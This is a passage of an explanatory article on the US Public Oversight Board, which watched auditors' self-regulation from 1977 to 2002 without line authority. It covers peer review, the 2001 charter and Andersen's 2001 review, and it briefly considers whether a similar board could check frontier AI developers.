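# Independent Oversight Boards Without Line Authority: How They Watch Self-Regulating Professions and Whether They Could Check AI Developers

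## What is an oversight board that cannot give orders?

An oversight board without line authority is a group of outsiders who watch how a profession or industry regulates itself and report what they find, but cannot order anyone to change. The fullest example is the Public Oversight Board (the Board), whose five members watched over the auditors of American public companies from 1977 until 2002. Law, health care, the press, nuclear weapons safety and social media have had broadly similar boards. In September 2026 the leading developers of artificial intelligence signed a voluntary accord to police themselves, and such a board is one possible check on them.

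Self-regulation means that the members of an occupation write the rules for their own work, check one another against those rules and discipline those who break them. An organisation that does this is a self-regulatory body. Line authority, a term from management, is the power to give a body orders, decide its budget or staff, or overrule its decisions. Oversight without line authority is the right to look, ask questions, criticise and recommend. The accounting professor Robert Mautz (1984) wrote in *Self-Regulation* that the Board on which he sat had "no line authority" but "considerable influence".

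### Auditors and AI developers

For more than ninety years, US law has required public companies whose shares trade on stock exchanges to publish financial reports audited by independent accountants. The PCAOB's *Investor Bulletin* (2025) explains that in an audit, an outside accounting firm examines the company's financial records and internal controls, then gives a written opinion on whether the financial statements present the company fairly, without material misstatement. A misstatement is material if the error or fraud is big enough to matter to someone relying on the statements. Investors read the opinion but never see the work behind it. A careless audit can produce the same opinion as a careful one, and investors may not discover the difference until the company collapses.

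A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write, program and reason across many subjects. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are examples. These companies do much of their own safety testing, so outsiders, like investors relying on an audit, see the published conclusions but little of the work. The comparison is imperfect because an auditor checks another company's accounts, while a developer's safety staff check their own employer's product.

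### Three layers

Audit firms themselves form the bottom layer. Each firm trains its people, reviews their work and fires the incompetent. Mautz called this private regulation. He thought it was the most pervasive kind, because every firm does it to some extent, and a powerful one, because an employer can end a career or reward a good one.

The firms jointly run a self-regulatory body that supervises them. For auditors of public companies, this was the SEC Practice Section (the Practice Section) of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), the accountants' professional association. By 2002 the Practice Section had about 1,300 member firms, which together audited more than 99 per cent of US-based companies registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the agency that regulates securities markets. It required every member to undergo peer review every three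 years, in which another firm inspected its quality controls.

The oversight board is the top layer, and it watches the self-regulatory body far more than it watches the firms. In the early 1980s, a peer review worked roughly as follows. The firm wrote down its quality control policies. Reviewers from another firm tested them by reading manuals, interviewing staff and examining the working papers of selected audits, then wrote a report. A committee of the Practice Section decided whether to accept the report. The Board's staff checked the reviewers by going through their working papers, attending the closing meeting, or reading the report and its accompanying letter of comments. Staff of the SEC, which everyone in the voluntary system knew was there although it was not part of that system, then looked at a sample of the same papers with the identity of the audits masked.

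### Why professions police themselves, and why outsiders want a watcher

The usual argument for self-regulation is that judging an audit takes an auditor's expertise. The Public Oversight Board's *In the Public Interest* (1993) made this case by comparing audit disputes with cases before the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), the self-regulatory body for stockbrokers and forerunner of FINRA. A typical NASD hearing lasted a few hours and turned on fairly simple questions, such as whether a broker had misappropriated a customer's money. The trial of one audit firm in Arizona had recently taken eleven months. The Board argued that a new tribunal for auditors would repeat what the courts and the SEC already did, and that the expense would raise the price of audits. The Board was defending the system it belonged to, in a report that began with accounting firms asking for its support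 against lawsuits, which is a reason to be cautious about its view of the costs. The difference in complexity between the two kinds of case is hard to dispute.

Pressure from Congress, rather than expertise, explains why the AICPA set up the Practice Section in 1977, after Senator Lee Metcalf had held hearings on the profession. Mautz recalled that its leaders believed in the programme but also felt they had no viable alternative. In 1978 the chairman of the SEC described the hearings as a demand for "meaningful self-discipline" and said he had very little desire to preside over more regulation of accountants. Both sides preferred a credible voluntary scheme to a statute.

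The system's weak point was credibility, since practising auditors wrote the standards and competing firms carried out the inspections. This arrangement drew extensive criticism, according to a speech published by the PCAOB. Firms could also choose their reviewers, and they paid for the reviews. Two firms could not review each other, but a partner who inspected a rival knew that another rival would soon inspect him, which gave him a reason to be lenient. The AICPA concluded that public confidence would rise if "prominent individuals of high integrity and reputation" observed the system. That was the stated aim, but confidence can rise without audits improving. The Board's first chairman, McCloy (1984), described its members as knowledgeable and respected people from outside public accounting who reviewed the whole effort and reported to the public each year.

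### Four bodies that it resembles

A statutory regulator has the force of law. Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to oversee auditors after the old Board's demise, and despite the similar name it is a different kind of institution. It sets auditing standards, inspects firms and disciplines them. No firm may audit a listed company without registering with it, so a firm can escape its rules only by giving up that work. The PCAOB's November 2026 reorganisation, discussed in *What PCAOB Division Reorganization Means For Enforcement* (Ceresney, June and Flinn, 2026), gave it five specialised enforcement units, whereas the old Board had no enforcement arm.

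A self-regulatory body supervised by a government agency falls between a regulator and a voluntary scheme. Members of the NASD judged one another, much as auditors did, but they acted under a federal statute and could order a broker to repay losses, fine him or bar him from the securities business. The SEC supervised them. Title 15 of the United States Code applies the same procedure to the PCAOB, which must promptly notify the SEC of every final sanction, and the SEC may review it. Congress made the PCAOB independent of accountants and subject to what Pildes, in *Putting Power Back Into Separation*, calls pervasive SEC control. A voluntary oversight board has no such agency above it, so nobody can enforce its conclusions.

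A company's audit committee is a group of its directors who oversee its accounts and deal with its auditor. The committee has real authority, but only over one company, and it knows mostly what others tell it. Some members of the Panel on Audit Effectiveness, whose *Report and Recommendations* (2000) the Board had commissioned, thought this a serious flaw. They argued that an audit committee cannot see for itself whether consulting fees have compromised an auditor's judgement, and must rely on the auditor to admit it. An oversight board with no access to files would also have to rely on what the people it oversees told it.

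An advisory panel has fewer powers and resources than any of these. The Panel on Audit Effectiveness proposed one to comment on the Board's projects and priorities, made up of nine to fifteen volunteers who would meet perhaps two to four times a year. Such advisers answer the questions they are given, whereas an oversight board picks its own questions, has a permanent staff to pursue them and can publish the answers.

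### The most that a voluntary body can do

GAO's *The Accounting Profession* (2002), a report by the investigative arm of Congress, quotes a 1983 address by Mautz on the limits of self-regulation. Public regulation has the full power of the state behind it, but a self-regulatory body can at most "exclude noncomplying members from whatever benefits group membership confers", or impose sanctions its members have voluntarily agreed to accept. It cannot subpoena records or witnesses.

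Expulsion from a professional body matters only as much as membership does. An accountant whom the AICPA expelled kept his licence, because only a state board of accountancy could revoke it. Members can also resign to avoid a sanction they find intolerable. Without subpoenas, a self-regulatory body may be unable to establish what happened. The Board pointed out in 1993 that an auditor's working papers cannot record what the auditor did not know. If a company forged its invoices, the proof is in the company's files and with employees who know about it and have good reason to stay silent.

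All this concerns the self-regulatory body in the middle layer. The oversight board has even less power, since it cannot exclude anyone itself and can only urge that body to do so.

A veteran of the Board, writing in the Journal of Accountancy's *The Public Oversight Board* (2000), called the idea of giving it line authority "a terrible mistake". It would have meant a bigger board, many more staff and probably a statute, when the SEC could already punish wrongdoers. The GAO also heard in its interviews that a board that runs a programme can hardly judge it impartially. That worry is fair, but it was also convenient for the AICPA, which used it to turn down a proposal that the Board oversee the hiring, pay and promotion of the staff who ran the self-regulatory programme. The arrangement for the PCAOB, in which one body acts and another reviews its actions, suggests that authority and impartial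 review can coexist if different people hold them.

### Where influence comes from

First, the board has access to records. If its staff can read the quality records that show how firms check their own work, a self-regulatory body cannot easily pass off a poor inspection as a good one.

It can also make problems public. The Board and the Panel on Audit Effectiveness both believed that this power gave the Practice Section a strong incentive to meet the Board's funding needs, since the Board could publicize any funding problem. What happened supports this belief only in part. The Board told the GAO in 2001 that it had the resources it needed, but its charter of that year capped its budget at $5.2 million, a limit its chairman had not supported.

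A legal backstop, meaning a public authority that can act on what the board finds, gives the criticism weight. For auditors this was the SEC, but its role was more limited than the Board's veteran implied. SEC officials told the Panel that, with limited resources, they ordinarily pursued accountants only where they alleged reckless conduct. They left ordinary carelessness largely to the profession and to private lawsuits.

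The board can also rely on the self-regulatory body's power of exclusion, if the body is willing to use it. Finally, the board's members can resign. In January 2002 the Board decided to dissolve itself after the SEC had planned a new regulatory structure for auditors without consulting it. Resignation draws more attention than most reports, but a board can do it only once, and its oversight then ends.

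### A simple model of when a firm complies

A firm that thinks only of money will comply with the rules when

C < p(R + E)

C is the cost of complying, p is the chance that someone finds a shortfall and acts on it, R is the loss from publicity, and E is the loss from exclusion.

The following figures are invented. Proper quality control would cost a firm $4 million. Publicity would cost it $15 million and exclusion $10 million, so R + E is $25 million. The firm is therefore better off complying only if p, the chance of being penalised, is above 4/25, or 0.16. Suppose that peer reviewers catch a shortfall 40 per cent of the time, and that the self-regulatory body acts on a quarter of what they catch. Then p is 0.4 × 0.25, or 0.10, and the expected penalty is $2.5 million, so the firm saves money by cutting corners. Now add a board that reads the review files and publicly criticises the self-regulatory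 body when it fails to act on the reviewers' findings, and suppose that the body begins to act three times out of four. Then p rises to 0.30 and the expected penalty to $7.5 million, and the firm is better off complying. The board has made the self-regulatory body more likely to act, without giving any orders or dealing with the firm.

The model omits fines and damages, which would add to the bracket. The Panel on Audit Effectiveness thought that lawsuits and the bad publicity around them might deter poor auditing at least as well as formal discipline. Firms also fall short for reasons other than calculation. Mautz described a school of thought which holds that most practitioners want to do good work and mainly need to learn how, and he considered peer review remarkably effective at teaching them. To the extent that he was right, firms will comply at values of p too low to satisfy the inequality.

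R is the term with the best evidence. Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017), in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, studied the share prices of firms that British financial regulators had penalised. In Britain, each enforcement case produces a single public announcement, so there is one price movement to measure. The reputational loss was nearly nine times the fine. The penalties came from public regulators, and criticism from a private board might well move prices less.

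The loss also appeared only when the misconduct had harmed customers or investors. When it had harmed third parties, Armour, Mayer and Polo (2011) reported in an earlier version of the study, the announcement had, if anything, a weakly positive effect on the share price. In the invented example, if the harm fell on bystanders and R dropped from $15 million to $3 million, the expected penalty would be 0.30 × $13 million, or $3.9 million. The firm would go back to cutting corners even though the board still read every file.

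## How was the Public Oversight Board set up, and what powers did it have?

The Board grew out of a decade in which large American companies failed or broke the law without warning from their auditors. The Penn Central railroad went bankrupt in 1970, the largest such failure since the 1930s. A few years later, hearings before Senator Frank Church revealed that some companies had bribed foreign officials to win business and hidden the payments from their auditors. Charles Bowsher, the Board's last chairman, told the Senate Banking Committee in March 2002 that these events and several failed audits had led to Senator Metcalf's hearings.

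Metcalf's subcommittee began looking at auditors in the autumn of 1975. Academics and small accounting firms complained to it that the eight largest firms, the Big Eight, dominated the bodies that wrote the profession's standards. Its staff published a critical study in January 1977, and the senators heard 39 witnesses over eight days between April and June. In their unanimous report, *Improving the Accountability of Publicly Owned Corporations and Their Auditors* (Senate Subcommittee on Reports, Accounting and Management, 1977), they preferred "self-initiated action by the private sector in cooperation with the SEC", but said Congress should propose mandatory reforms if progress was too slow.

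The AICPA set up the Practice Section and the Board in September 1977, two months before the senators reported. Representative John Moss opened House hearings early in 1978 by repeating, according to the SEC, that he would legislate unless the profession produced "persuasive evidence" of effective steps. That June he and four colleagues introduced a bill to create a self-regulatory body for accountants under direct SEC oversight, modelled on the stockbrokers' NASD. Congress did not pass it. While Moss wanted stricter regulation, some of the AICPA's own members objected to the Practice Section and sued over the way the association had set it up.

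### The committees and the Board beside them

Practising accountants ran the Practice Section through its Executive Committee, which set membership requirements, dues and the budget, decided on sanctions and appointed the other committees. The Peer Review Committee supervised the inspections of firms and imposed corrective measures when inspectors found deficiencies. The Quality Control Inquiry Committee dealt with audits that had led to lawsuits or government investigations. It examined whether the allegations pointed to a weakness in the firm's quality controls or in the profession's standards, but did not decide whether the firm was to blame for the audit. Two smaller groups handled technical questions with the SEC and circulated warnings about emerging audit problems. According to the GAO, all members of these groups were volunteers and certified public accountants who belonged to the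 AICPA.

Two other AICPA bodies were outside the Practice Section. The Auditing Standards Board wrote the rules for conducting audits. The Professional Ethics Executive Committee, which led the AICPA's Ethics Division, disciplined individual accountants and wrote rules on their independence from clients. If the Quality Control Inquiry Committee suspected that an individual had broken professional standards, it passed the case to the Ethics Division. Until 2001 the Public Oversight Board's remit covered only the Practice Section, so it could follow a case against a firm but had no authority over the case against the partner who had signed the audit.

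The SEC stood behind all of them. Its staff sampled peer review papers, reviewed the Board's work and read summaries of closed inquiry cases. In its *Report to Congress on the Accounting Profession and the Commission's Oversight Role* (1978), the SEC promised to make its own inquiry if a firm left the Practice Section or lost its membership. The commissioners thought this prospect might "lend" a voluntary organisation enough authority to make its discipline work. Firms could at first choose whether to join, but in 1988 the AICPA changed its bylaws to require any member who audited an SEC-registered company to work for a firm in the Practice Section.

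### Who sat on the Board, and who paid for it

The first chairman was John J. McCloy, who served until 1984. *Recalling the Public Oversight Board (1977–2002)* (Flesher and Sharp, 2014) describes him as a diplomat and public servant with no background in accounting. The SEC told Congress in 1978 that the AICPA had apparently had difficulty filling the Board's seats, perhaps because of the size of the responsibility, and that the Board had been slow to begin work as a result.

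Once the Board was running, it appointed its own members, chairman and staff. Later members came from senior posts in government and business. When Bowsher became chairman in 1999, the Journal of Accountancy's *Public Oversight Board Elects New Leaders* (1999) noted that he had spent 15 years as Comptroller General, head of the GAO. His vice-chairman, Donald Kirk, had chaired the Financial Accounting Standards Board, which writes companies' accounting rules. In 2000 the Board chose Paul O'Neill, chairman of the aluminium company Alcoa. Bowsher said in the Journal of Accountancy's *Business and Government Veteran Joins POB* (2000) that O'Neill's main contribution would be his long experience as a senior executive. In 2001 the other three members were Norman Augustine, a former chief executive of Lockheed Martin, John Biggs, who ran the pension fund TIAA-CREF, and Aulana Peters, a lawyer and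 former SEC commissioner.

The Board's members did not practice auditing, but they had ties to the profession and its clients. The Public Oversight Board's *Final Annual Report 2001* (2002) shows that Bowsher had been a partner at Arthur Andersen, the firm that later audited Enron, from 1971 to 1981, and Kirk a partner at Price Waterhouse until 1973. All five members in 2001 were also directors of public companies, which are the audit firms' clients. The members therefore came from a narrow circle, and none had made a career of speaking for small investors or prosecuting bad audits. These ties do not prove that any member was lenient, and someone who had never dealt with an auditor might have understood much less.

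The members served part-time. In 2001, an unusually busy year, they held six regular meetings and two special ones. A small permanent staff, which grew from six people in 1999 to thirteen as the Board's duties expanded, did the daily work. The budget was $2.5 million in 1999. For comparison, the Practice Section's rules applied to more than 128,000 professionals at firms that audited about 17,000 public companies.

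Dues that firms paid to the Practice Section funded the Public Oversight Board. On its website, preserved as *About the POB* (2003), the Board stated that its power to set its own budget and appoint its own members ensured its independence. But Bowsher testified to the senators that the firms controlled the Board's funding through the Practice Section, which had refused in 2000 to pay for reviews it did not want. His account is more convincing, because a board that sets its own budget still depends on its funders.

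### What the Board could and could not do

For its first 23 years the Board had no formal charter. It worked under its own bylaws and the Practice Section's organisation document, so the body it watched had written part of its terms of reference. The SEC observed in 1978 that the AICPA had not given the Board direct authority over the Practice Section's activities, and that the Board had not asked for it.

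Its powers were these:

- to attend committee meetings and observe peer reviews in the field
- to read the papers that the reviewers produced
- to comment on cases, rules and proposals
- to publish an annual report and any other report it thought necessary
- to commission studies of the profession from outsiders.

The Board could not punish a firm or subpoena its records, and it did not appoint the members of the committees it watched. It had no authority over the Ethics Division or the thousands of AICPA firms that audited only private businesses. Those firms had a separate programme of peer review.

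On 17 January 2002, after Enron's collapse, the Board sent a letter urging the Quality Control Inquiry Committee to review Andersen's audits of Enron for 2000 and earlier years. It also asked the committee to consider restricting the work of the people who had done those audits, and to look for problems common to the whole profession. The Board sent copies to members of Congress, the SEC, the GAO, the AICPA and the largest firms, and posted the letter on its website. It had no means of opening the Enron files itself, but it could ask for a review and publicize the request.

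The Board's lack of power sometimes made it useful as a go-between. For two years the SEC and the Practice Section had disagreed about how much of the peer review papers government staff could see, because firms feared exposing their clients' secrets. The SEC's chairman credited the Board's "effective leadership" with helping the two sides reach an agreement, in the letter that opens the SEC's *Report to Congress on the Accounting Profession and the Commission's Oversight Role* (1980).

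### Early doubts about a board of this kind

Harold Williams, the SEC's chairman when the Board began, set out early on what it would need to succeed. In *Professional Self-Governance*, a speech to an AICPA conference, Williams (1978) called the Board the key to the whole programme. He said it would need members of stature who were committed to independence, enough time, staff and money, freedom from obstruction, and effective oversight of discipline. Above all, its members had to be willing to criticise and able to publish their criticism, because publicity would give the Board its "greatest clout". Williams also predicted that such schemes tend to break down when serious problems surface at one or more of the largest firms, so he wanted the Practice Section to sanction large members as well as small ones.

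John Burton, a Columbia University professor and former chief accountant of the SEC, was more pessimistic when he testified to a House committee in 1978. He expected people to see peer review as "mutual back scratching", and he thought it highly doubtful that a part-time board could replace regulation by statute, either in reality or in the public's eyes. Williams believed that good people with enough money and freedom might make up for the board's lack of legal power, but Burton thought they probably could not.

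The SEC backed Williams conditionally. It told Congress in July 1978 that the Board's lack of "line" authority would not necessarily be fatal. If the Practice Section did not respond to the Board's recommendations, however, the SEC would conclude that the profession's scheme needed changing or ending. The alternatives it listed were to expand its own reviews and investigations, to register accountants and require peer review of them, or to create a comprehensive self-regulatory body. In 1980 it gave the profession more time, until the end of the first full cycle of peer reviews in 1981, but noted that the Practice Section's procedure for sanctions was still untested. The same year it described the Board's duty as being the "conscience and critic" of the self-regulatory effort, a phrase the Board kept quoting until it closed.

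Bowsher quoted both warnings to the Senate in 2002 and said they had proved correct. By then he was arguing for a new statutory body, and it is easy to find warnings of a failure after it has happened. Williams's warning is more useful for judging the Board because his conditions can be checked one by one.

### The studies, and the Panel's plan for a stronger Board

The Board used its power to study the profession on three main occasions. In 1993 it published *In the Public Interest*, which covered standards, public confidence in auditors, and lawsuits. A year later a small advisory panel led by Donald Kirk, who later joined the Board, examined auditor independence and urged auditors to treat a company's board of directors, not its managers, as their client.

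The Panel on Audit Effectiveness produced the largest study. In September 1998 the SEC, worried by several prominent financial frauds, asked the Board to find out whether recent changes in auditing served investors. The Board appointed eight people to the panel, including two former SEC commissioners, two former heads of the American Stock Exchange and, as chair, a former head of Price Waterhouse. In August 2000 the panel recommended, among other things, that the largest firms undergo peer review every year and that the profession strengthen its disciplinary process.

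The Panel also criticised how the profession governed itself. Its committees had too few public members and no common leadership, they communicated poorly with one another and with the SEC, and the public saw discipline as slow and ineffective. The Panel recommended giving the Board more authority under a formal charter. It also considered putting standard-setting and discipline under the Board, as Britain was starting to do, but decided against it, partly because the British system was too new to judge.

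### The charter of February 2001

Negotiations over the charter took more than a year. In its last annual report, the Public Oversight Board blamed the delay on objections from the AICPA and the firms. The AICPA's directors approved the text on 9 February 2001. The GAO later compared the charter with the Panel's proposals. The main points were as follows.

| The Panel's proposal for the Board | Outcome in the charter |
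|---|---|
| Oversee the Auditing Standards Board and the Independence Standards Board | Accepted |
| Commission special reviews of the profession | Accepted, after consulting the Executive Committee |
| Limit members to two five-year terms | Accepted |
| Oversee the ethics committee's independence rules for auditors of public companies | Refused |
| Decide its own budget, which the profession must fund | Refused; consultation on the budget, under a ceiling |
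| Approve appointments to the Executive Committee and the standards boards | Refused; consultation on members, and a right to concur in the choice of chairs for the Executive Committee and the Auditing Standards Board |
| Oversee hiring, pay and promotion of the staff who served those bodies | Omitted |
| Appoint the committee that nominates new Board members | Changed; the AICPA chose one of its three members |
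| Set up an advisory council | Replaced by an annual outreach meeting |

The chairman of the ethics committee gave several reasons for keeping the Board out. The SEC set the independence rules for auditors of public companies, few of the committee's cases involved members of Practice Section firms, and the committee had added five public members of its own. The GAO was not persuaded, because the SEC's chief accountant had told it that when the SEC's own rules did not cover a question about a public company's auditor, his staff might consider the ethics committee's rulings in deciding it. The committee could therefore influence the independence of the auditors the Board was set up to watch.

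The refusal to give the Board a right of approval over appointments may have mattered less, because the Board expected consultation to produce much the same committees. It closed fifteen months later, before it could find out.

The AICPA also rejected the Panel's proposal that peer reviewers treat the Board as their client. The Panel wanted reviewers to see themselves as serving the public and to bring problems to the Board early. The Peer Review Committee replied that the change would not affect the quality of reviews, and that reports should come to the committee because it ran the programme. The Board objected that the committee was acting as management, and that reviewers should answer to somebody outside management. The Board's argument was stronger, since auditors were being told to report to independent directors for the same reason.

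One of the Public Oversight Board's new powers, which concerned the Independence Standards Board, lasted only five months. The SEC and the AICPA had created the Independence Standards Board in 1997 to write independence rules for auditors of public companies, with four members from the public and four from the profession. The SEC grew dissatisfied with its progress and issued its own rules in November 2000, and in July 2001 the SEC and the AICPA agreed to close it. The GAO judged that this left the Public Oversight Board in the same position on auditor independence as before the Panel reported.

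The Board also could not amend the charter by itself. An amendment needed the votes of two-thirds of the Board's members and the agreement of the AICPA's directors, so the association could veto any increase in its overseer's powers.

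## How did the Board check auditors' quality records, and what did it miss?

The Board learned about audit quality mostly by watching others inspect audits. The Practice Section checked its members through peer review and, once an audit had led to a lawsuit, through the Quality Control Inquiry Committee. The Board's staff followed both processes and read the papers they produced. In the last weeks of 2001, just after Enron collapsed, both had to deal with its auditor, Arthur Andersen. When the Board wrote its final report the following spring, neither the peer reviewers nor the committee had opened the Enron audit files.

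### One peer review from start to finish

A review began when the firm chose its reviewer. Under the rules in force in late 2001, set out in *SECPS reference manual* (Melita and Jones, 2002), the firm could hire another member of the Practice Section or ask an approved association of accounting firms to assemble a team. The reviewing firm normally needed a clean report from its own latest peer review. The team captain, the partner who led the work, had to be a practising auditor with recent training in peer review and could not lead more than three reviews of the same firm in a row. Firms that shared profits, staff or offices could not review one another. However, a reviewer could own shares in a client of the firm under review if he kept away from that client's audit.

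The firm and the captain then agreed which twelve months to examine, and the firm described its quality controls in a questionnaire. Professional standards required controls in five areas: independence and integrity, staff management, choice of clients, conduct of audits, and the firm's monitoring of its own work. The reviewers estimated how likely the firm was to do poor audits and how likely its controls were to stop them. The higher the risk, the more offices and audits they had to examine, though they could examine fewer if the firm's own inspections held up when tested. The rules gave no formula for any of this and left it to the reviewers' judgement.

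In each office they visited, the reviewers checked whether people followed the firm's procedures, and they read the reports and working papers of the audits they had picked. Before finishing, they had to reconsider whether they had looked at enough. They then presented their findings to the firm's senior partners at a closing meeting and explained what kind of report they would write.

Reviewers could examine the professional side of a firm but not its business side. They could compare the hours budgeted for an audit with the hours staff spent on it, but they did not ask what the client paid. They could check that the firm promoted competent people, but not how it paid them. They ignored most tax and consulting work. The Panel on Audit Effectiveness wanted reviews to cover the business matters closest to audit quality. Some of its members complained that auditors' pay depended heavily on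 their success in selling consulting services, which made it harder for auditors to be sceptical of the managers who bought those services. Reviewers who followed the rules would not have seen this pressure because they could not examine pay.

The reviewers could issue three kinds of report. An unmodified, or clean, report gave reasonable assurance that the firm's controls worked. A modified report identified a significant exception, and an adverse report meant that the system had failed. Reviewers usually attached a letter of comments listing lesser weaknesses, and the firm replied by letter. Even sizeable firms did not always get clean reports. When Ernst & Young reviewed McGladrey & Pullen in 2001, it issued a modified report because some recently merged offices had not checked work thoroughly enough before releasing it. None of the faulty work involved a public company.

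The report then went to the Peer Review Committee, which had at least fifteen members, all from firms in the Practice Section. The whole committee considered firms with thirty or more SEC clients, and a task force that met once or twice a month dealt with the others. The committee judged the reviewer's work as well as the firm's, and could ask the firm for corrective action before accepting the report. The working papers stayed confidential, but once the committee had accepted the report, the AICPA placed it in a public file with the letter of comments and the firm's reply. The AICPA put this file on its website in December 2001.

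A reader of the public file could easily take a clean report to mean more than it did. The Public Oversight Board explained that a clean report gave no assurance about any single audit and did not guarantee that none of the firm's clients would have to restate their accounts. The GAO reported that the Panel thought the profession's quality control standards were so broad that a firm with weaker practices could still get a clean report.

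### Three levels of oversight

The Board's staff checked every peer review to some extent, at one of three levels. In the 2000–2001 review year, Practice Section members underwent 368 reviews.

| Level | What the Board's staff did | Reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Visit | Went to the firm during the review, read the reviewers' working papers, assessed their qualifications and took part in the closing meeting | 48 |
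| Full reading | Read the report and all the working papers, and questioned the reviewers about them | 99 |
| Selective reading | Read the report and some of the working papers | 221 |

The staff gave more attention to firms that had many public clients, were facing their first review, or had a record of lawsuits, government enforcement or poor reports. They also watched reviewers more closely if those reviewers' earlier work had disappointed them.

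The Board gave only a selective reading to six in ten reviews, covering 221 firms. These included 112 of the 256 public-company auditors reviewed that year. The Practice Section's staff either visited those 112 firms or read their papers in detail. So for more than two-fifths of the public-company auditors reviewed, the closest second look came from employees of the body the Board was supposed to watch.

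The staff seem to have given more weight to a firm's size than to a bad record when deciding whom to visit. They visited 41 per cent of the firms with more than five SEC clients, but only three (21 per cent) of the firms that had SEC clients and a modified previous report. The visits were thorough, and the staff often read the client's financial statements and the auditors' working papers as well as the reviewers' notes.

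In the 99 full readings, the staff concluded that the reviewers had properly dealt with every significant matter. The reviewers may have been that good, or people who read a reviewer's notes may tend to see what the reviewer saw. The Board's figures are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

The Board supervised the five largest firms, known as the Big Five, more continuously. Its staff spent more than 400 hours on KPMG's review of Ernst & Young in 2001, starting at the planning stage, and went to half the offices KPMG visited. The Board's chairman suggested changes to KPMG's letter of comments before KPMG presented its findings, though he could not order any.

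In July 2001 the Peer Review Committee, with the Board's agreement, postponed the full reviews of four large firms outside the Big Five because too many big reviews fell in the same year for anyone to oversee them properly. Each of those firms had a shorter review of how it had designed its controls.

The Board also wanted to be involved earlier, but the profession resisted. The Peer Review Committee refused to let reviewers treat the Board as their client. Instead, it offered to have reviewers address their reports to the committee as well as to the firm, so that the committee would act as an audit committee does in a company. The Panel told the GAO that this did not meet the intent of its proposal.

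Even in the closely watched reviews of 2001, reviewers sometimes discussed their first findings with the auditors before the Board's staff became involved. They also showed some draft reports to the firms before the Board had seen them. A firm could therefore persuade reviewers to soften or drop a criticism before the Board knew about it.

### What the SEC could see

Since 1982, a memorandum of understanding had given the SEC access to the peer review papers and to the Board's files on its own oversight, so that the SEC's staff could judge for themselves whether the review standards were sound, whether reviewers applied them properly and whether the Board was doing its job. For the 2000–2001 year, they went to the Board's offices and examined the reviewers' papers and the Board's files for 38 firms. They read only the Board's files for another 52, bringing the total to about a quarter of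 that year's reviews. They also came after each meeting of the Quality Control Inquiry Committee to read the files of closed cases and discuss them with the staff.

This access gave the Board a reason to be careful, since a government agency could see if it had been lax. But the SEC had stopped telling the public whether it thought peer review was effective at improving firms' controls. Some of its earlier annual reports had assessed this, but the Board noted that those for 2000 and 2001 did not. The SEC's staff also shared the Board's main limitation, because they were reading the papers of reviews that others had planned. They could not find faults from those papers in an audit the reviewers had never opened.

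### When an audit ended in court

A firm had thirty days to tell the Quality Control Inquiry Committee about any lawsuit, indictment or announced official investigation that alleged a deficient audit of a public company. The committee started work almost at once, while the AICPA's Ethics Division usually waited two or three years for the courts to finish.

The committee first read the complaint, the company's accounts and other public documents. If it found nothing in them to question about the firm's controls or staff, it closed the case, as it did in 7 of the 95 cases it closed between July 2000 and March 2002. In the other 88, a small task force met representatives of the firm and asked how the auditors had handled the disputed areas and whether the same thing could happen elsewhere in the firm. The Board's staff attended nearly all of these meetings, 99 in that period, and wrote a report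 on every case for the Board to discuss. The committee finally rated each case from 1 to 4. A 4 committed the Ethics Division to investigate the individuals, and a 1 or 2 meant the division would close its own file.

The committee was well placed to notice problems across the profession. In one case a company had changed how it valued certain reserves, and the committee wondered whether the auditor should have drawn attention to the change in its report. It surveyed the Big Five, found that only one would have done so, and asked the Auditing Standards Board to consider the question. It also noticed that auditors who could not get customers to confirm a sale usually checked shipping documents instead, which do not exist for software licences. A court deciding a single lawsuit would have had little reason to follow up either point.

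The committee was much worse placed to find out what had gone wrong in a particular audit. The Board acknowledged in its final report that the committee did not meet the people who had done the work and only occasionally read working papers. It relied on public documents and on the auditors' colleagues, who reviewed the audit in order to answer the committee's questions, so in effect the firm investigated itself. One Big Five firm reported a number of cases late, and another sent people so badly prepared that several cases needed more than one meeting.

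Anyone suing a firm could subpoena the committee's files, so firms had good reason to speak carefully and hand over little in writing. The committee still had candid conversations with firms, which the Panel valued. Those conversations were probably easier because the committee kept few records that a plaintiff's lawyer could use.

The committee could still form suspicions on this evidence, but it could not prove them. Of 177 closed cases in one summary, 65 showed signs of fraud by the company's managers. In 34 of those, the committee questioned whether the auditors had done enough, so it did not accept that a dishonest client always excused the auditor.

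### Arthur Andersen in 2001

Deloitte & Touche reviewed Andersen in 1998 and reported no problems, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Arthur Andersen's Audit Standards Pass Review*. In 2001 it reviewed the year that ended on 31 August and looked at 240 of Andersen's audits. At first it did not select the Houston office, which was mainly responsible for auditing Enron, one of Andersen's largest clients.

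In November, less than a week before the scheduled closing meeting, Enron announced it would restate its accounts for 1997 to 2000 and the first half of 2001. Investors soon sued Andersen. Deloitte decided it needed to do more work before reaching a conclusion, and Andersen also asked it to do more.

Deloitte then reviewed a sample of the Houston office's other audits, along with Andersen's policies, training and guidance in the areas that the restatement had exposed. These included special purpose entities (separate companies that a business can use to keep debts off its own balance sheet), energy trading contracts, dealings between a company and its insiders, shares issued in return for a promise of payment, and errors that auditors had noticed but allowed a client to leave uncorrected. Deloitte tested how Andersen had handled these matters in audits at Houston and three other offices.

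The Board's staff spent about 700 hours on the review, far more than on Ernst & Young's. Three or four of them followed Deloitte's work, so each spent about five weeks on it. They read Deloitte's plans, working papers and analysis, went to most of the offices under review and attended the closing meeting in Houston. A Board member joined them for the final meeting with Andersen's senior management in December.

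Nobody in the review read the Enron audits. The rules let a firm withhold the papers of an audit that was under litigation or government investigation. The reviewers then had to consider how large and complex the missing audit was, examine similar audits, and look at other work by the people who had supervised it. Deloitte examined similar audits, but the Board's account of the review does not mention any check on the Enron partners' other work.

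Deloitte gave Andersen a clean report, and the Board's staff agreed with it. Accountancy Age's *Andersen audits slated by DTT* (2002) listed modest criticisms: poor documentation of some procedures, weaknesses in communication with clients' audit committees, and shortcomings in the letters in which a client's managers vouch for what they have told the auditor. Andersen announced the result in early January 2002, a month after Enron filed for bankruptcy, and called it "the most extensive peer review in the firm's history".

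The clean report may have been accurate about the firm as a whole. Suppose that one audit in a hundred at a large firm is seriously defective, that the reviewers pick 240 at random, and that they recognise every bad one they open. The chance that they find at least one is

1 − 0.99²⁴⁰ ≈ 0.91

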